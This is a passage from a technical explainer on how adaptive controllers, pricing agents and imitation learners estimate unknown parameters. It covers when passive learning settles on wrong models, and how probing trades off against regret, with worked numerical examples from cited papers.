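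The method relies on the difference between commanded and actual joint movements, which depends on the load and the ground. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network on walks guided by its own poor early predictions, because a network trained only on good walking would fail as soon as the robot stumbled. The robot walked on sand, mud and hiking trails without a failure, and succeeded in 70 per cent of trials down stairs on a trail. Its training had not included stairs or sinking ground.

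The eight numbers do not have to match any physical quantity. Kumar and colleagues point out that some parameters have identical effects on what the robot can observe, and that the policy doesn't need to separate them. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of the damping gain of a joint's controller and the viscous friction in the joint. Both produce a torque proportional to the joint's speed, and the joint's motion depends only on their combined effect, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

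Other systems estimate physical quantities directly. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a network to report the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk. Its estimates reached the true values within about 0.4 seconds of a sudden change. They compared it on a real robot with the same walking policy set for a standard, undamaged robot, in ten trials per condition:

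| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Front-right leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| Front-right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg payload | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg payload | 0% | 50% |

Ten trials is a small sample, but the direction is the same in every row. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) uses a similar network to estimate how a payload changes the torso's inertial properties. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) estimates only the total force on the robot, not the full state of the payload.

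Mass and joint range are well suited to learning from routine walking, because every stride loads the legs and swings the joints. A motor's maximum torque, however, affects the motion only when the controller commands more than the motor can deliver. Li and colleagues' network also outputs a torque limit for each joint, but their tests varied only joint range and mass, so they don't show whether the network can recover torque limits during ordinary walking.

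Friction is a similar case. Suppose a network learns to estimate the friction coefficient from simulated walks, with coefficients spread evenly between 0.05 and 4.5, the range Kumar and colleagues used in training. If the gait never needs more than 0.5 to avoid slipping, all surfaces above 0.5 produce nearly the same motion. A network that minimises squared error will then output about 2.5, the average of the possible values, whether the true coefficient is 0.6 or 4, and this output will look just like a well-founded estimate. In practice, small slips may narrow the range of possible values. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that the hidden numbers these methods produce usually come without a calibrated measure of confidence.

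Good walking also doesn't prove that the robot has learned the parameter. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study robots that walk without cameras and can detect a stair only by touching it. They note that a successful policy may have retained information about the terrain or merely exploited correlations in its training. To find out, they tested whether a linear readout could recover physical variables from the policy's internal state. It could for selected variables, up to and including the layer before the action output.

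The length of the history matters for the same reason as the forgetting factor. Li and colleagues found that accuracy improved as the history grew to about 50 time steps, then levelled off or declined. *LLA-MPPI* (2026) tests a robot on a slope while the ground becomes more slippery, using 10,000 candidate combinations of slope and friction. The error in its friction estimate falls and then rises as the history gets longer, because a short history leaves too much sensor noise and a long one includes data from before the friction changed.

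A robot gets data about the objects it handles only once it touches them. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a robot pushes a box from smooth concrete onto a turf mat. The robot stalls on the mat under a policy set for average friction, but pushes harder and keeps going under one that estimates friction during the push. The push that the task requires therefore also reveals the box's friction. The robots in *Learning What Matters* (2026) instead probe for such properties, lifting objects to learn their mass and scrubbing surfaces to learn their friction.

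### Parameters the agent cannot influence

Some unknown quantities, like the room's constant heat leak, are *exogenous*, meaning that the agent cannot influence them. Demand for a product, rainfall and wind are often exogenous too.

*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) studies decision problems of this type, called Exo-MDPs. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of decisions whose effects depend on the current state. In an Exo-MDP, the state has one part that the agent's actions affect, such as stock on a shelf, and an exogenous part that they do not affect, such as demand. The agent knows the reward and how the first part responds to actions and demand. The only thing it does not know is the probability distribution of the exogenous part.

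Under these assumptions, the agent can replay a recorded sequence of demands against any policy and compute exactly what that policy would have earned. Sinclair and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two sailing routes, made before the wind is known:

| Wind | Probability | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |
| Average duration | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

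A sailor who always takes route 1 still observes the wind. If the sailor knows how long each route takes in each wind, they can learn from a log of route 1 that route 2 is better on average. A sailor without that knowledge would have to sail both routes to find this out.

Hindsight learning extends replay. For each recorded sequence, an optimiser computes the best decisions given the whole sequence, and a policy without access to future data learns from the results. This introduces some bias, since the best decision in hindsight can differ from the best decision at the time, but Sinclair and colleagues find the bias small for many resource problems. In simulations with real data from a large cloud provider, their method performed 0.1 to 5 per cent better at placing virtual machines on servers than the rules then in use. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching*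 (2026) also replays stored sequences to compute how a policy's cost changes with its settings.

Two papers from 2026 prove that an agent can learn such problems without exploring at all. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, give the example of a reservoir whose level follows

next level = level + inflow − release.

Suppose there are 100 possible water levels, 20 classes of inflow and 10 possible releases. A general-purpose learner has to estimate the outcome of each of the 20,000 combinations, and it gets data only on the combinations its own actions lead to. A learner that is given the equation needs to estimate only how each of the 20 inflow classes tends to develop, and the weather provides that data whatever policy it follows. The algorithm of Maran and colleagues therefore omits the usual bonus for trying uncertain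 actions.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove similar guarantees for problems in which stock levels and actions can vary continuously. In their experiments, on small random problems and on storage with fluctuating prices, the purely greedy methods did better than versions with an exploration bonus. They also prove that for every purely greedy algorithm there is a problem with unknown dynamics or an unknown reward on which it keeps doing worse than the best policy, however long it runs. They therefore describe the exogenous structure as necessary, but this result concerns the worst case. A room with known b and unknown a also has unknown dynamics, and there the algorithm of Cassel and colleagues does well without exploring, because noise reveals a.

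In practice, the hardest assumption to check is that the agent has no influence. Maran and colleagues note that evaporation depends on a reservoir's surface area, and so possibly on its level. They treat net inflow as exogenous only for reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. In a shallow reservoir, an operator who always keeps the water low would get no data on how much evaporates when the reservoir is full. Trading raises a similar problem, since large orders move the price. Maran and colleagues point to earlier work that keeps the price exogenous by moving this effect into the reward. But the trader then has to know how large the effect is, and placing only small orders provides little data on it.

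### Demand that the shop does not see

The exogenous results also assume that the agent observes the exogenous variable. In Liang and colleagues' inventory example, the shop learns the day's demand even when it exceeds the stock. Many real shops see only their sales, which are the smaller of demand and stock. If a shop stocks 10 loaves and sells out, it records 10 sales whether 12 or 30 people wanted one. Operations researchers call this *censored demand*.

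Suppose a shop buys loaves for 1 each, sells them for 3 and throws away any left over. On half of all days, demand is 5 loaves. On the other half, the busy days, demand is either always 12 or always 30, and the owner doesn't know which.

| Daily stock | Average profit if busy-day demand is 12 | Average profit if it is 30 | Do sales distinguish the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | No |
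| 12 | 13.5 | 13.5 | No |
| 13 | 12.5 | 14.0 | Yes |
| 30 | −4.5 | 22.5 | Yes |

Customers' behaviour doesn't depend on the stock, so demand is exogenous, and an owner who could observe it directly would learn it passively. An owner who sees only sales has to stock at least 13 loaves to tell whether busy-day demand is 12 or 30. If it is 30, the best stock is also 30, so the owner learns the answer by stocking the best amount. If it is 12, the best stock is 12, which sells out on every busy day and so never rules out 30, and the owner can confirm the truth only by stocking extra loaves as a probe. The probe is cheap in this example, because a thirteenth loaf costs 1 per day and the owner waits two days on average for a busy day. If demand turns out to be 30, raising the stock from 12 to 30 earns an extra 9 per day.

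Knowing the form of the demand distribution can make up for some of the missing data. If customers arrive independently, so that daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, a shop with 10 loaves sells out on about 76 per cent of days when mean demand is 12, and on nearly every day when it is 30. The owner can then estimate the mean from how often the shop sells out, but the estimate is only as good as the assumed distribution. Better measurements would avoid that dependence. The owner could count the customers who leave without bread, or record the time of each sale, since bread that sells out by ten in the morning suggests much higher demand than bread that lasts until closing.

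## How a learner that never probes settles on a wrong model

The baker couldn't learn the demand for bread because sales don't show all of it, but a shop that records everything can also fail to learn. The shop acts on its estimate, which limits the data it collects, and those data then fit the estimate even if it is wrong.

### A price that confirms the wrong demand curve

Suppose a shop sells an average of 10 − p units a day at price p, and the units cost it nothing. Revenue is p·(10 − p), so the best price is 5, which earns 25 a day. The owner, however, believes that average sales are 13.33 − 2p, and so charges 3.33 and expects to sell 6.67 units a day. The shop does sell 6.67 units a day on average, because the true and believed demand lines cross at that price, and revenue is 22.2, as the owner expected. The sales data therefore give the owner no evidence that the belief is wrong, and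 the shop earns 2.8 a day less than it could for as long as the price stays the same.

Many other wrong beliefs confirm themselves in the same way:

| Believed daily sales | Price charged | Sales, expected and actual | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.67 − 0.5p | 6.67 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 10 − p (the truth) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 13.33 − 2p | 3.33 | 6.67 | 22.2 |
| 16 − 4p | 2 | 8 | 16 |

For every price between 0 and 10, some straight demand line correctly predicts sales at that price and makes the price look best. A seller who never changes the price learns one point on the true line but not its slope, just as a controller that keeps its feedback gain K fixed learns a + b·K but not a and b separately.

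The owner could form this belief from just two slightly unusual days. If the shop sells 7.33 units at a price of 3, where average sales are 7, and 5.33 units at a price of 4, where average sales are 6, the line through the two points is 13.33 − 2p.

More days at a price of 4 would expose the error, because the shop would sell 6 units on average where the owner expects 5.33. But the owner, relying on the wrong model, expects such a day to bring in only 21.3, which is 0.9 less than usual. It would actually bring in 24, which is 1.8 more than usual.

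Real sales vary from day to day, so an owner who refits the line every evening will change the price a little every morning. These changes provide some information about the slope, but they may fade before they provide enough. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using CVP*, conclude that a seller who always charges the price that looks best may never learn the optimal one.

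### Where the estimates can settle

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, describe in general where such a learner ends up. A controlled Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Their agent has a finite list of candidate parameter values and a fixed control rule for each. At every step it picks the value that makes the record so far most probable and applies the rule for that value.

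"Adaptive Control of Markov Chains, I: Finite Parameter Set" (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) proves that the parameter estimate converges to some value α*. Under the control rule for α*, a system with parameter α* would have the same transition probabilities as the true system, so α* fits the data that the rule produces. The theorem allows α* to differ from the true value, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

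For example, a machine has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down in any week if it is serviced and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. Its manager considers two models, the true one and one in which servicing is useless and the chance is always 10 per cent. The manager starts with the true model, and services the machine every week under that model and never under the other.

If the machine breaks down in week one, the record is five times as probable under the wrong model, so the manager stops servicing. Without servicing, both models predict the same chance of a breakdown, so the ratio stays at five to one forever. Each good week with servicing favours the true model by a factor of 1.09, so it takes 19 good weeks to outweigh one breakdown. A breakdown in any of the first 19 weeks therefore ends servicing for good, and the chance of this is 32 per cent.

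The opposite mistake corrects itself. If servicing were useless but the manager believed it worked, the manager would keep servicing the machine, see it break down five times as often as expected, and soon conclude that servicing doesn't help. A learner of this kind can keep wrongly believing that an action is useless because that belief stops it from taking the action.

Limiting a learner's actions to a fixed range can also leave it with a wrong model. In 1976 T. W. Anderson and John Taylor simulated an agent that refits a straight line by least squares after each step and then picks the action that should hit a target. Their results suggested that the estimates always converge to the true values. Lai and Robbins (1982) disproved this in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*. In their counterexample, as *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi,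 2017) recounts, the actions can converge to the edge of the permitted range when the best action lies elsewhere.

Suppose the output is x plus noise, the target is 5, and x has to lie between 0 and 10. The agent tries x = 9 and, because of noise, reads 10.5. It then tries x = 10 and reads about 10. The line through these points slopes downwards and reaches 5 at x = 20, so the agent chooses the highest setting allowed, 10. It keeps reading about 10, as the line predicts. As long as the average of those readings stays below 10.5, the agent's model still wrongly implies that higher settings lower the output, so the agent never tries the correct setting of 5.

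### How likely the trap is

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, a paper that *Management Science* published in 2012, calculate the probability of getting stuck. Their seller offers a price to one customer at a time and knows that one of two demand models is true. In their main example, the probability that a customer buys at price p is either

1.4 − 0.9p (model 0) or 0.8 − 0.3p (model 1).

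The best price is 0.78 under model 0 and 1.33 under model 1. At a price of exactly 1, both models predict that half of the customers buy, so a sale or a refusal gives no evidence about which model is true. Harrison and colleagues call such a price *uninformative*.

The seller updates a probability q that model 1 is true, using Bayes' rule, and charges whatever price maximises expected revenue from the next customer. When q is 2/3, the average of the two models is 1 − 0.5p, for which the best price is 1. That price is uninformative, so q stays at 2/3 and the price stays at 1. Compared with a seller who knew the model, the seller loses about 8 per cent of revenue under model 0 and 6 per cent under model 1.

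For straight demand lines, Harrison and colleagues prove that q cannot jump over 2/3, so a seller who starts at q = 0.5 ends at either 0 or 2/3. Averaged over all possible outcomes, a Bayesian belief stays at its starting value. The final values must therefore average 0.5, which means the seller ends at 2/3 with probability 0.75.

If model 1 is true, q can't fall to zero, since that would mean certainty in a false model, so the seller always gets stuck. The seller must then get stuck half of the time when model 0 is true. In general, for a starting belief q₀ at or below the trap q̂,

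P(stuck, given model 0) = q₀·(1 − q̂) / (q̂·(1 − q₀)).

The loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. In their simulations, it reached about 27 customers' worth of ideal revenue after 500 customers. They also prove that the total loss stays bounded, however many customers arrive, if the price stays at least a fixed distance from the uninformative one. With a distance of 0.2, the total levelled off at about 7 customers' worth.

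Keskin and Zeevi prove a similar result for an agent that considers every possible value of a parameter instead of two. The output is y = θ·x + noise, and the agent estimates θ by least squares and chooses x as an increasing function of the estimate. In one of their applications, a physician knows how patients respond to a standard dose and adjusts the dose for more responsive patients. If x is the departure from the standard dose, a physician whose estimate gives x = 0 prescribes everyone the standard dose and learns nothing more about θ.

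In the numerical example, θ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The first action is 1, and each later action is x = θ̂ − 1, where θ̂ is the current estimate of θ. An estimate of 1 therefore makes the action 0, which gives no information about θ. After 10,000 steps, the estimate had settled near 1 in 20 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs, and it was still there in the same runs after 30,000 steps.

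A least-squares estimate becomes accurate only as the sum of squared actions grows. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the true value if this sum grows without limit, and to 1 if it levels off. An estimate that starts below 1 normally has to rise past 1 to reach 2.5, but it slows down as it approaches 1. The average correction at each step is roughly proportional to the square of the action, so it is about a hundred times smaller at an estimate of 0.99 than at 0.9. After the first reading, the estimate is below 1 about 31 per cent of the time.

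The theorem shows that the trap has positive probability for every true value of θ except the uninformative one, and for every smooth rule whose slope stays between two positive limits. It doesn't establish how large that probability is. The 20 per cent figure comes from simulation and applies only to that example.

A changing parameter does not necessarily free the agent from a wrong model. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ rise slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fall back in a repeating cycle, 20 per cent of the runs still settled near 1. When the agent's action is almost zero, the change has little effect and the agent hardly detects it. The agent escapes if θ keeps moving away from the uninformative value faster than a critical rate.

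### When the agent escapes or the error is harmless

These results depend on the agent being able to reach an uninformative action. Harrison and colleagues give an example with curved demand in which the seller never reaches one. As q rises past 0.54, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller never charges it and learns the true model exponentially fast. In their experiments with several families of demand curves, however, traps were typical. Keskin and Zeevi similarly prove that the estimate always reaches the truth if the agent can rule out the uninformative value in advance. For example, a physician who knew that θ was at least 1.5 would never settle on the standard dose.

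The task may also force the action to vary. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), which studies an online retailer, cites a 2015 result by den Boer and Zwart on shops that sell a limited stock over repeated seasons. The best price depends on how much stock remains, so the price keeps changing, and a slightly modified version of certainty equivalence learns the demand curve. But the retailer in the 2026 paper also bids for advertising. If it concludes that advertising is not worth paying for, it bids zero and learns nothing more about how customers respond to advertisements. Zero is the only uninformative bid, unlike in pricing, where the uninformative price can be positive.

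Keskin and Zeevi prove that an agent can also avoid the trap in a broad class of problems, without deliberate exploration, by estimating only from a suitably chosen window of recent data. Near the trap, recent actions are small and a short record gives a noisy estimate, which is less likely to settle there.

Sometimes the agent settles on a wrong model and loses nothing. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) describe a 1985 result by Becker, Kumar and Wei on an adaptive regulator whose estimates converge to the true parameters multiplied by a random number. The regulator still converges to the right controller. The self-tuning regulator in the room example likewise ended with double the true values of both parameters. The shop owner's error does cost money, because the best price depends on the slope, which the record does not determine.

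Planning ahead doesn't always prevent a learner from settling on a wrong model either. The economist McLennan and a co-author study agents that take the value of experiments into account but discount the future. They show that if a short-sighted agent has a positive probability of getting stuck, so does an optimal planner that discounts the future heavily enough. For such a planner, the future benefit of the information is too small to make up for the immediate loss from experimenting.

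### Bursting

An agent that forgets old data can escape a wrong estimate but can also lose a correct one. In 1985 the control theorist Brian Anderson analysed a pattern called *bursting*, in which an adaptive controller works well for a long time, suddenly becomes unstable, and then recovers. Good control keeps the system steady or makes its data repetitive, so the estimator gets little new information. The estimates drift until they produce a bad controller. The resulting instability supplies new data, the estimates recover, and the cycle can start again.

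Suppose the room has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and the agent sets u = −(â/b̂)·x and estimates both parameters with a forgetting factor of 0.99. While the gain stays at 1.8, the agent can learn from new data only that a − 1.8·b is zero. After 500 steps, any earlier data that separated a from b has less than 1 per cent of its original weight. The estimates can then drift together to, say, â = 0.036 and b̂ = 0.02. Because their ratio is still 1.8, the room's temperature looks normal.

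Suppose â rises by 0.06, an ordinary error for a memory of about 100 steps. With b̂ = 0.5, this would have changed the gain from 1.8 to 1.92, which is harmless. With b̂ = 0.02, it changes the gain to 4.8. The temperature difference then reverses sign and grows by 50 per cent at each step, so a difference of one degree exceeds seven degrees after five steps. These swings show that a − 4.8·b = −1.5. Together with the earlier a − 1.8·b = 0, this gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and the temperature settles again.

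During the quiet period, the agent cannot detect the drift from its prediction errors, because the estimates still predict routine data well. An engineer would have to monitor the amount of information behind each estimate to detect the problem early. Without forgetting, the old data would have kept the estimates from drifting.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

People and firms can keep wrong beliefs about each other in the same way. Suppose a firm could earn 2 by entering a new market if the incumbent shares it, but would lose 1 in a price war. The firm is convinced that entry would start a price war, so it stays out and never sees that the incumbent would share the market.

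The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined this situation in 1993 as a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs, though they may be wrong about situations that never arise. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, is stricter. It requires each player's strategy to be best against what the others would actually do, which rules out staying out when the incumbent would share.

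The shop owner's problem is a one-player version of this, with customers in place of the incumbent. In a game with several learners, what each one can observe also depends on the others' actions. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2022) studies players who update both their beliefs about an unknown parameter and their strategies. It proves that they are sure to reach the true parameter and the matching equilibrium if and only if the parameter is identifiable at equilibrium. It also gives conditions for players to reach the strategies of fully informed players while still unsure of the parameter, as the regulator in Becker, Kumar and Wei does.

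### Copying an expert who already knows

Copying an expert does not solve this problem if the expert already knows the parameter, because such an expert has no reason to probe for it. A driver who knows the road is icy brakes early and gently from the first corner, and one who knows it is dry brakes late. Neither taps the brakes to test the surface, so a learner that studies recordings of both will see good driving on each surface but no example of how to tell the surfaces apart.

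The recordings can also mislead the learner about its own actions. Late braking in the recordings is good evidence of a dry road because the driver knew the road, but the learner's own late braking is not evidence when it is only a guess.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to act without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

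P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The model is now certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is still 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as *interventions*, a term from the theory of causation for values set from outside. In the formula above, the 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that an informed expert would choose box 1. They do not apply to an uninformed choice, so the calculation should leave them out, which gives 0.5. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects", so the model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

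In a demonstration by Ortega and colleagues, a model imitated an expert who knew which of a slot machine's several arms paid out most often and usually played it. When the model counted its own choices as evidence of which arm was best, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs of 20 rounds. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several arms and was playing the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Ortega and colleagues also apply the argument to language models, which can treat a sentence they generated earlier in a conversation as evidence that the sentence is true.

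Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a similar problem with five arms over 2,000 rounds, averaging over 100 trials. The learner saw only a plus or a minus after each pull. In one of their settings, the expert played the right arm 80 per cent of the time, and the feedback was wrong 30 per cent of the time. The learner that treated its own choices as if the expert had made them picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it was right one time in five. The learner that did not use its own choices as evidence eventually matched the expert.

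Bayes' rule explains why the first learner doesn't respond to failure. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and sees a minus. If arm 3 were the right arm, an expert would pull it with probability 0.8 and see a minus with probability 0.3, which gives 0.24. If another arm were right, the expert would pull arm 3 with probability 0.05 and see a minus with probability 0.7, which gives 0.035. The learner takes the failed pull as nearly seven-to-one evidence that arm 3 is right. Without the terms for the expert's choice, the ratio is 0.3 to 0.7, and the learner soon switches to another arm.

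Swamy and colleagues call this repetition *latching* and cite reports of it in steering, braking and acceleration by self-driving systems. They found that a small change in either error rate could determine whether the first learner latched. A rough calculation suggests that, with the same expert, that learner would abandon a wrong arm only if the feedback were wrong less than about 6 per cent of the time. Latching is less likely when the expert makes more errors, because the expert's choices are then weaker evidence.

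### What on-policy training corrects

A programmer who knows all the probabilities can delete the misleading terms by hand, but a neural network trained on recordings has no separate terms to delete, so it has to learn the difference during training. In *on-policy* training, the learner trains on the situations that its own actions lead to. In one such method, DAgger, the expert shows what it would have done in each of those situations, and the learner is trained to choose the same actions. Ortega and colleagues use a similar scheme, which they call counterfactual teaching. The expert's answer corrects the learner's prediction, but the learner's own action determines what happens next. Kumar and colleagues trained their walking robot's estimator in much the same way.

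Swamy and colleagues compared DAgger with *behavioural cloning*, which trains only on recordings of the expert. They used simulated running robots with a target speed that only the expert knew from the start. One learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and another wasn't told the target until step 200. Giving the learner its last five observations and actions should have helped it infer the target, but the extra history made behavioural cloning perform worse on average. It caused no sharp decline with DAgger, and over time the DAgger learner with history predicted the expert's actions better than the one without.

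They also prove bounds on how far a learner falls behind the expert. For on-policy training with DAgger or similar methods,

long-run average gap ≤ ε·H,

where ε is the learner's eventual error in matching the expert, and H measures how much it costs the expert to recover from a single mistake. Early errors drop out of this bound, so a learner that eventually makes no errors does as well as the expert on average. The bound for training on recordings adds up all errors from the first step onwards. Swamy and colleagues prove that for some problems this weaker bound is exact. A learner can then match the expert ever more closely on the expert's own recordings and still do worse when it acts for itself.

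On-policy training requires a simulator, a safe place to practise or an expert who can answer questions. Ortega and colleagues left open how to get the same effect from recordings alone. If the learner picks a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. More recordings would not solve this, because one that starts with the learner's action may come from a situation with a different hidden parameter.

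Even with correct beliefs and on-policy training, an imitator may never learn to probe. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize worth 10, and the player can pay 1 to read a label that shows which. A player who reads the label earns 9, compared with an average of 5 from guessing. An expert who already knows the prize's location never pays to read the label. If the trainer asks this expert what to do, the expert answers "open box 1" or "open box 2", so the imitator learns to guess.

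The guarantees of Swamy and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume that the learner's history eventually reveals the hidden information under every policy it might follow. A history without the label doesn't reveal it. A learner that trains on the prize instead of the expert's choices could discover that the label is worth its fee, but only if it sometimes reads the label during training.

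## What probing costs and when it cannot be avoided

A label that costs 1 to read and adds 5 to the expected prize is clearly worth reading. The decision is harder in control problems, because the agent chooses how much to probe and each probe improves its estimate only a little.

### Two growth rates

How much to probe depends on how much a wrong estimate raises the average cost. That cost is lowest at the best gain, so its slope there is zero, and a small error raises it only in proportion to the square of the error. Cassel and colleagues rely on a general version of this fact, which Horia Mania and co-authors proved in 2019.

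To see how regret grows, set all constants to one. If routine data reveal the parameter, the squared error after t steps is about 1/t, and so is the extra cost of step t. Over T steps the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ log T + 0.58,

which is about 10 for 10,000 steps.

Now suppose that only probes reveal the parameter, and that the agent adds a random probe with variance s² to every action. The probes cost T·s² in total. They reduce the squared error to 1/(T·s²), and acting for T steps on an estimate that accurate costs 1/s². Together,

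regret ≈ T·s² + 1/s².

For 10,000 steps this gives:

| Probe variance s² | Cost of probing | Cost of acting on the estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |

The total is smallest at s² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Over 10,000 steps, that is about 200 for the agent, compared with about 10 for a passive learner. Over a million steps, the totals are about 2,000 and 14. The agent's average per step still falls as the run gets longer, from 0.02 to 0.002.

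This calculation slightly underestimates the total because it assumes the agent has its final accuracy from the start. A more realistic agent probes more at first and less later. If the variance of its probes at step t is 1/√t, the total is about 3√T, and the agent doesn't need to know T in advance. Jedra and Proutiere reduce the variance of their probes at this rate when A and B are both unknown.

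Shrinking the probes faster doesn't bring regret down to log T, as Akbari, Gharesifard and Linder (2022) explain in *Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems*. To keep the regret from probing near log T, their variance has to shrink like 1/t. Over 10,000 steps, such probes add only about 10 to the regret, but they also provide only about 10 units of information, so the squared error is still about 0.1 at the end. Acting on estimates this poor adds more than 1,000 to the regret in total.

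### When the task supplies the information

An agent that knows B can achieve the lower rate, because noise reveals A. Cassel and colleagues prove that its regret grows no faster than the square of log T. Jedra and Proutiere improve this bound to log T, which matches a lower bound that Tze Leung Lai proved in 1986.

When the agent knows A but not B, both pairs of rates still hold if the best controller keeps using every input. Under u = −k·x, ordinary actions provide information about b in proportion to k², so a smaller gain makes b harder to learn. In Cassel and colleagues' algorithm, halving the best gain makes the warm-up about 16 times as long.

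Whether the agent needs to probe to learn the input gain also depends on the length of the run. If the state has a variance of about 1 and k = 0.03, ordinary actions have a variance of about k², or 0.0009. The best probe for 10,000 steps has variance 0.01, so ordinary actions supply less than a tenth of the information the agent would want, and it has to probe. For 100 million steps, the best probe has variance 0.0001, so ordinary actions supply about nine times the information the agent would want, and it can learn the gain without probing.

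### A weak actuator with an unknown sign

Cassel and colleagues prove that regret can grow like √T even when there is only one state and one action and the agent knows a. Their proof uses the weak actuator described earlier, for which the agent doesn't know the sign of b.

The agent has two simple options. It can leave the unit off, which costs a little at every step, or it can act until it knows the sign. Suppose it wants the two signs' predictions to be two standard deviations apart. With noise of variance 1, that takes a total squared action of 1/b². A rough calculation for a million steps gives:

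| Size of b | Cost of leaving the unit off | Cost of learning the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 6 | 62,500 |
| 0.016 | 100 | 3,900 |
| 0.04 | 625 | 625 |
| 0.4 | 48,500 | 6 |

The agent learns the sign of b with almost no loss when b is large, and the sign hardly matters when b is tiny. The hardest case is b near 0.04, where probing and not probing each lead to a loss of 625. In a run 100 times as long, the two losses are equal at a smaller b and are ten times as large, so the loss in the hardest case grows like √T, where T is the length of the run.

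At b = 0.016, learning the sign costs about 40 times as much as it saves, so the agent should leave the unit off and never learn it. The shop owner with the wrong demand curve, by contrast, would have recovered the cost of trying another price for a few days.

An agent could try something cleverer than these two options, so Cassel and colleagues prove a bound for every possible algorithm. They set b² to 1/(4√T), which makes b about plus or minus 0.016 for a million steps, and consider two cases:

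- If the agent's total squared action exceeds √T/4, or 250, the actions themselves cost too much.
- If the total is at most 250, the records under the two signs are so similar that the probability of any event differs by at most 25 percentage points. With probability at least 3/8, the agent then acts in the wrong direction, or not at all, on at least half of the steps.

Either way, regret is at least √T/3100 − 4 when the noise has variance 1. This bound is positive only for runs of more than about 154 million steps. It shows that regret must eventually grow at least in proportion to √T, but gives little information about how large regret is in a run of realistic length.

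### Uninformative optimal policies

Ziemann and Sandberg identify a general condition that forces regret to grow like √T. They call a problem *uninformative* if the parameters can change in some direction such that:

- the optimal policy yields no Fisher information in that direction, at the true parameters or anywhere near them; and
- the optimal gain changes.

The agent then needs to know something that good control doesn't reveal.

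The stable room, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, is an example when the cost is x² + u² and both parameters are unknown. Its best gain is 0.62. Under that gain, raising a by 0.062 and b by 0.1 leaves the data unchanged but raises the best gain to 0.69, so an agent that can't tell the two rooms apart can't know which gain to use.

The proof rests on a link between information and regret. In an uninformative direction, the agent learns only by departing from the optimal policy. Both the information it gains and the regret it pays are sums of squared departures, so the information is at most a constant L times the regret R. The rest follows in three steps:

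1. With at most L·R units of information, the squared error is at least about 1/(L·R).
2. Acting on that error for T steps costs about T/(L·R).
3. This cost is part of R, so R is at least about T/(L·R), which means that R is at least about √(T/L).

For example, suppose L = 1 and an agent had a regret of 10 after 10,000 steps. It would have at most 10 units of information and a squared error of at least 0.1. Acting on that error would have added about 1,000 to the regret, which contradicts the assumed regret of 10.

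Ziemann and Sandberg show that almost every system is uninformative when A and B are both completely unknown, so regret normally grows like √T. When A is known, regret grows this way only if the controller hardly uses some input. Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster had already proved in 2020 that regret for an unknown system with n states and m inputs must grow at least like √(n·m²·T), and gave an algorithm that nearly achieves this rate. Doubling the number of inputs doubles this bound, while doubling the number of states raises it by about 40 per cent.

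The constants can matter more than these dimensions. In an unstable system, Ziemann and Sandberg's lower bound grows without limit as b approaches zero. An agent with a weak actuator can leave it off in a stable room, but in an unstable room it has to control the temperature with an actuator whose effect is poorly known.

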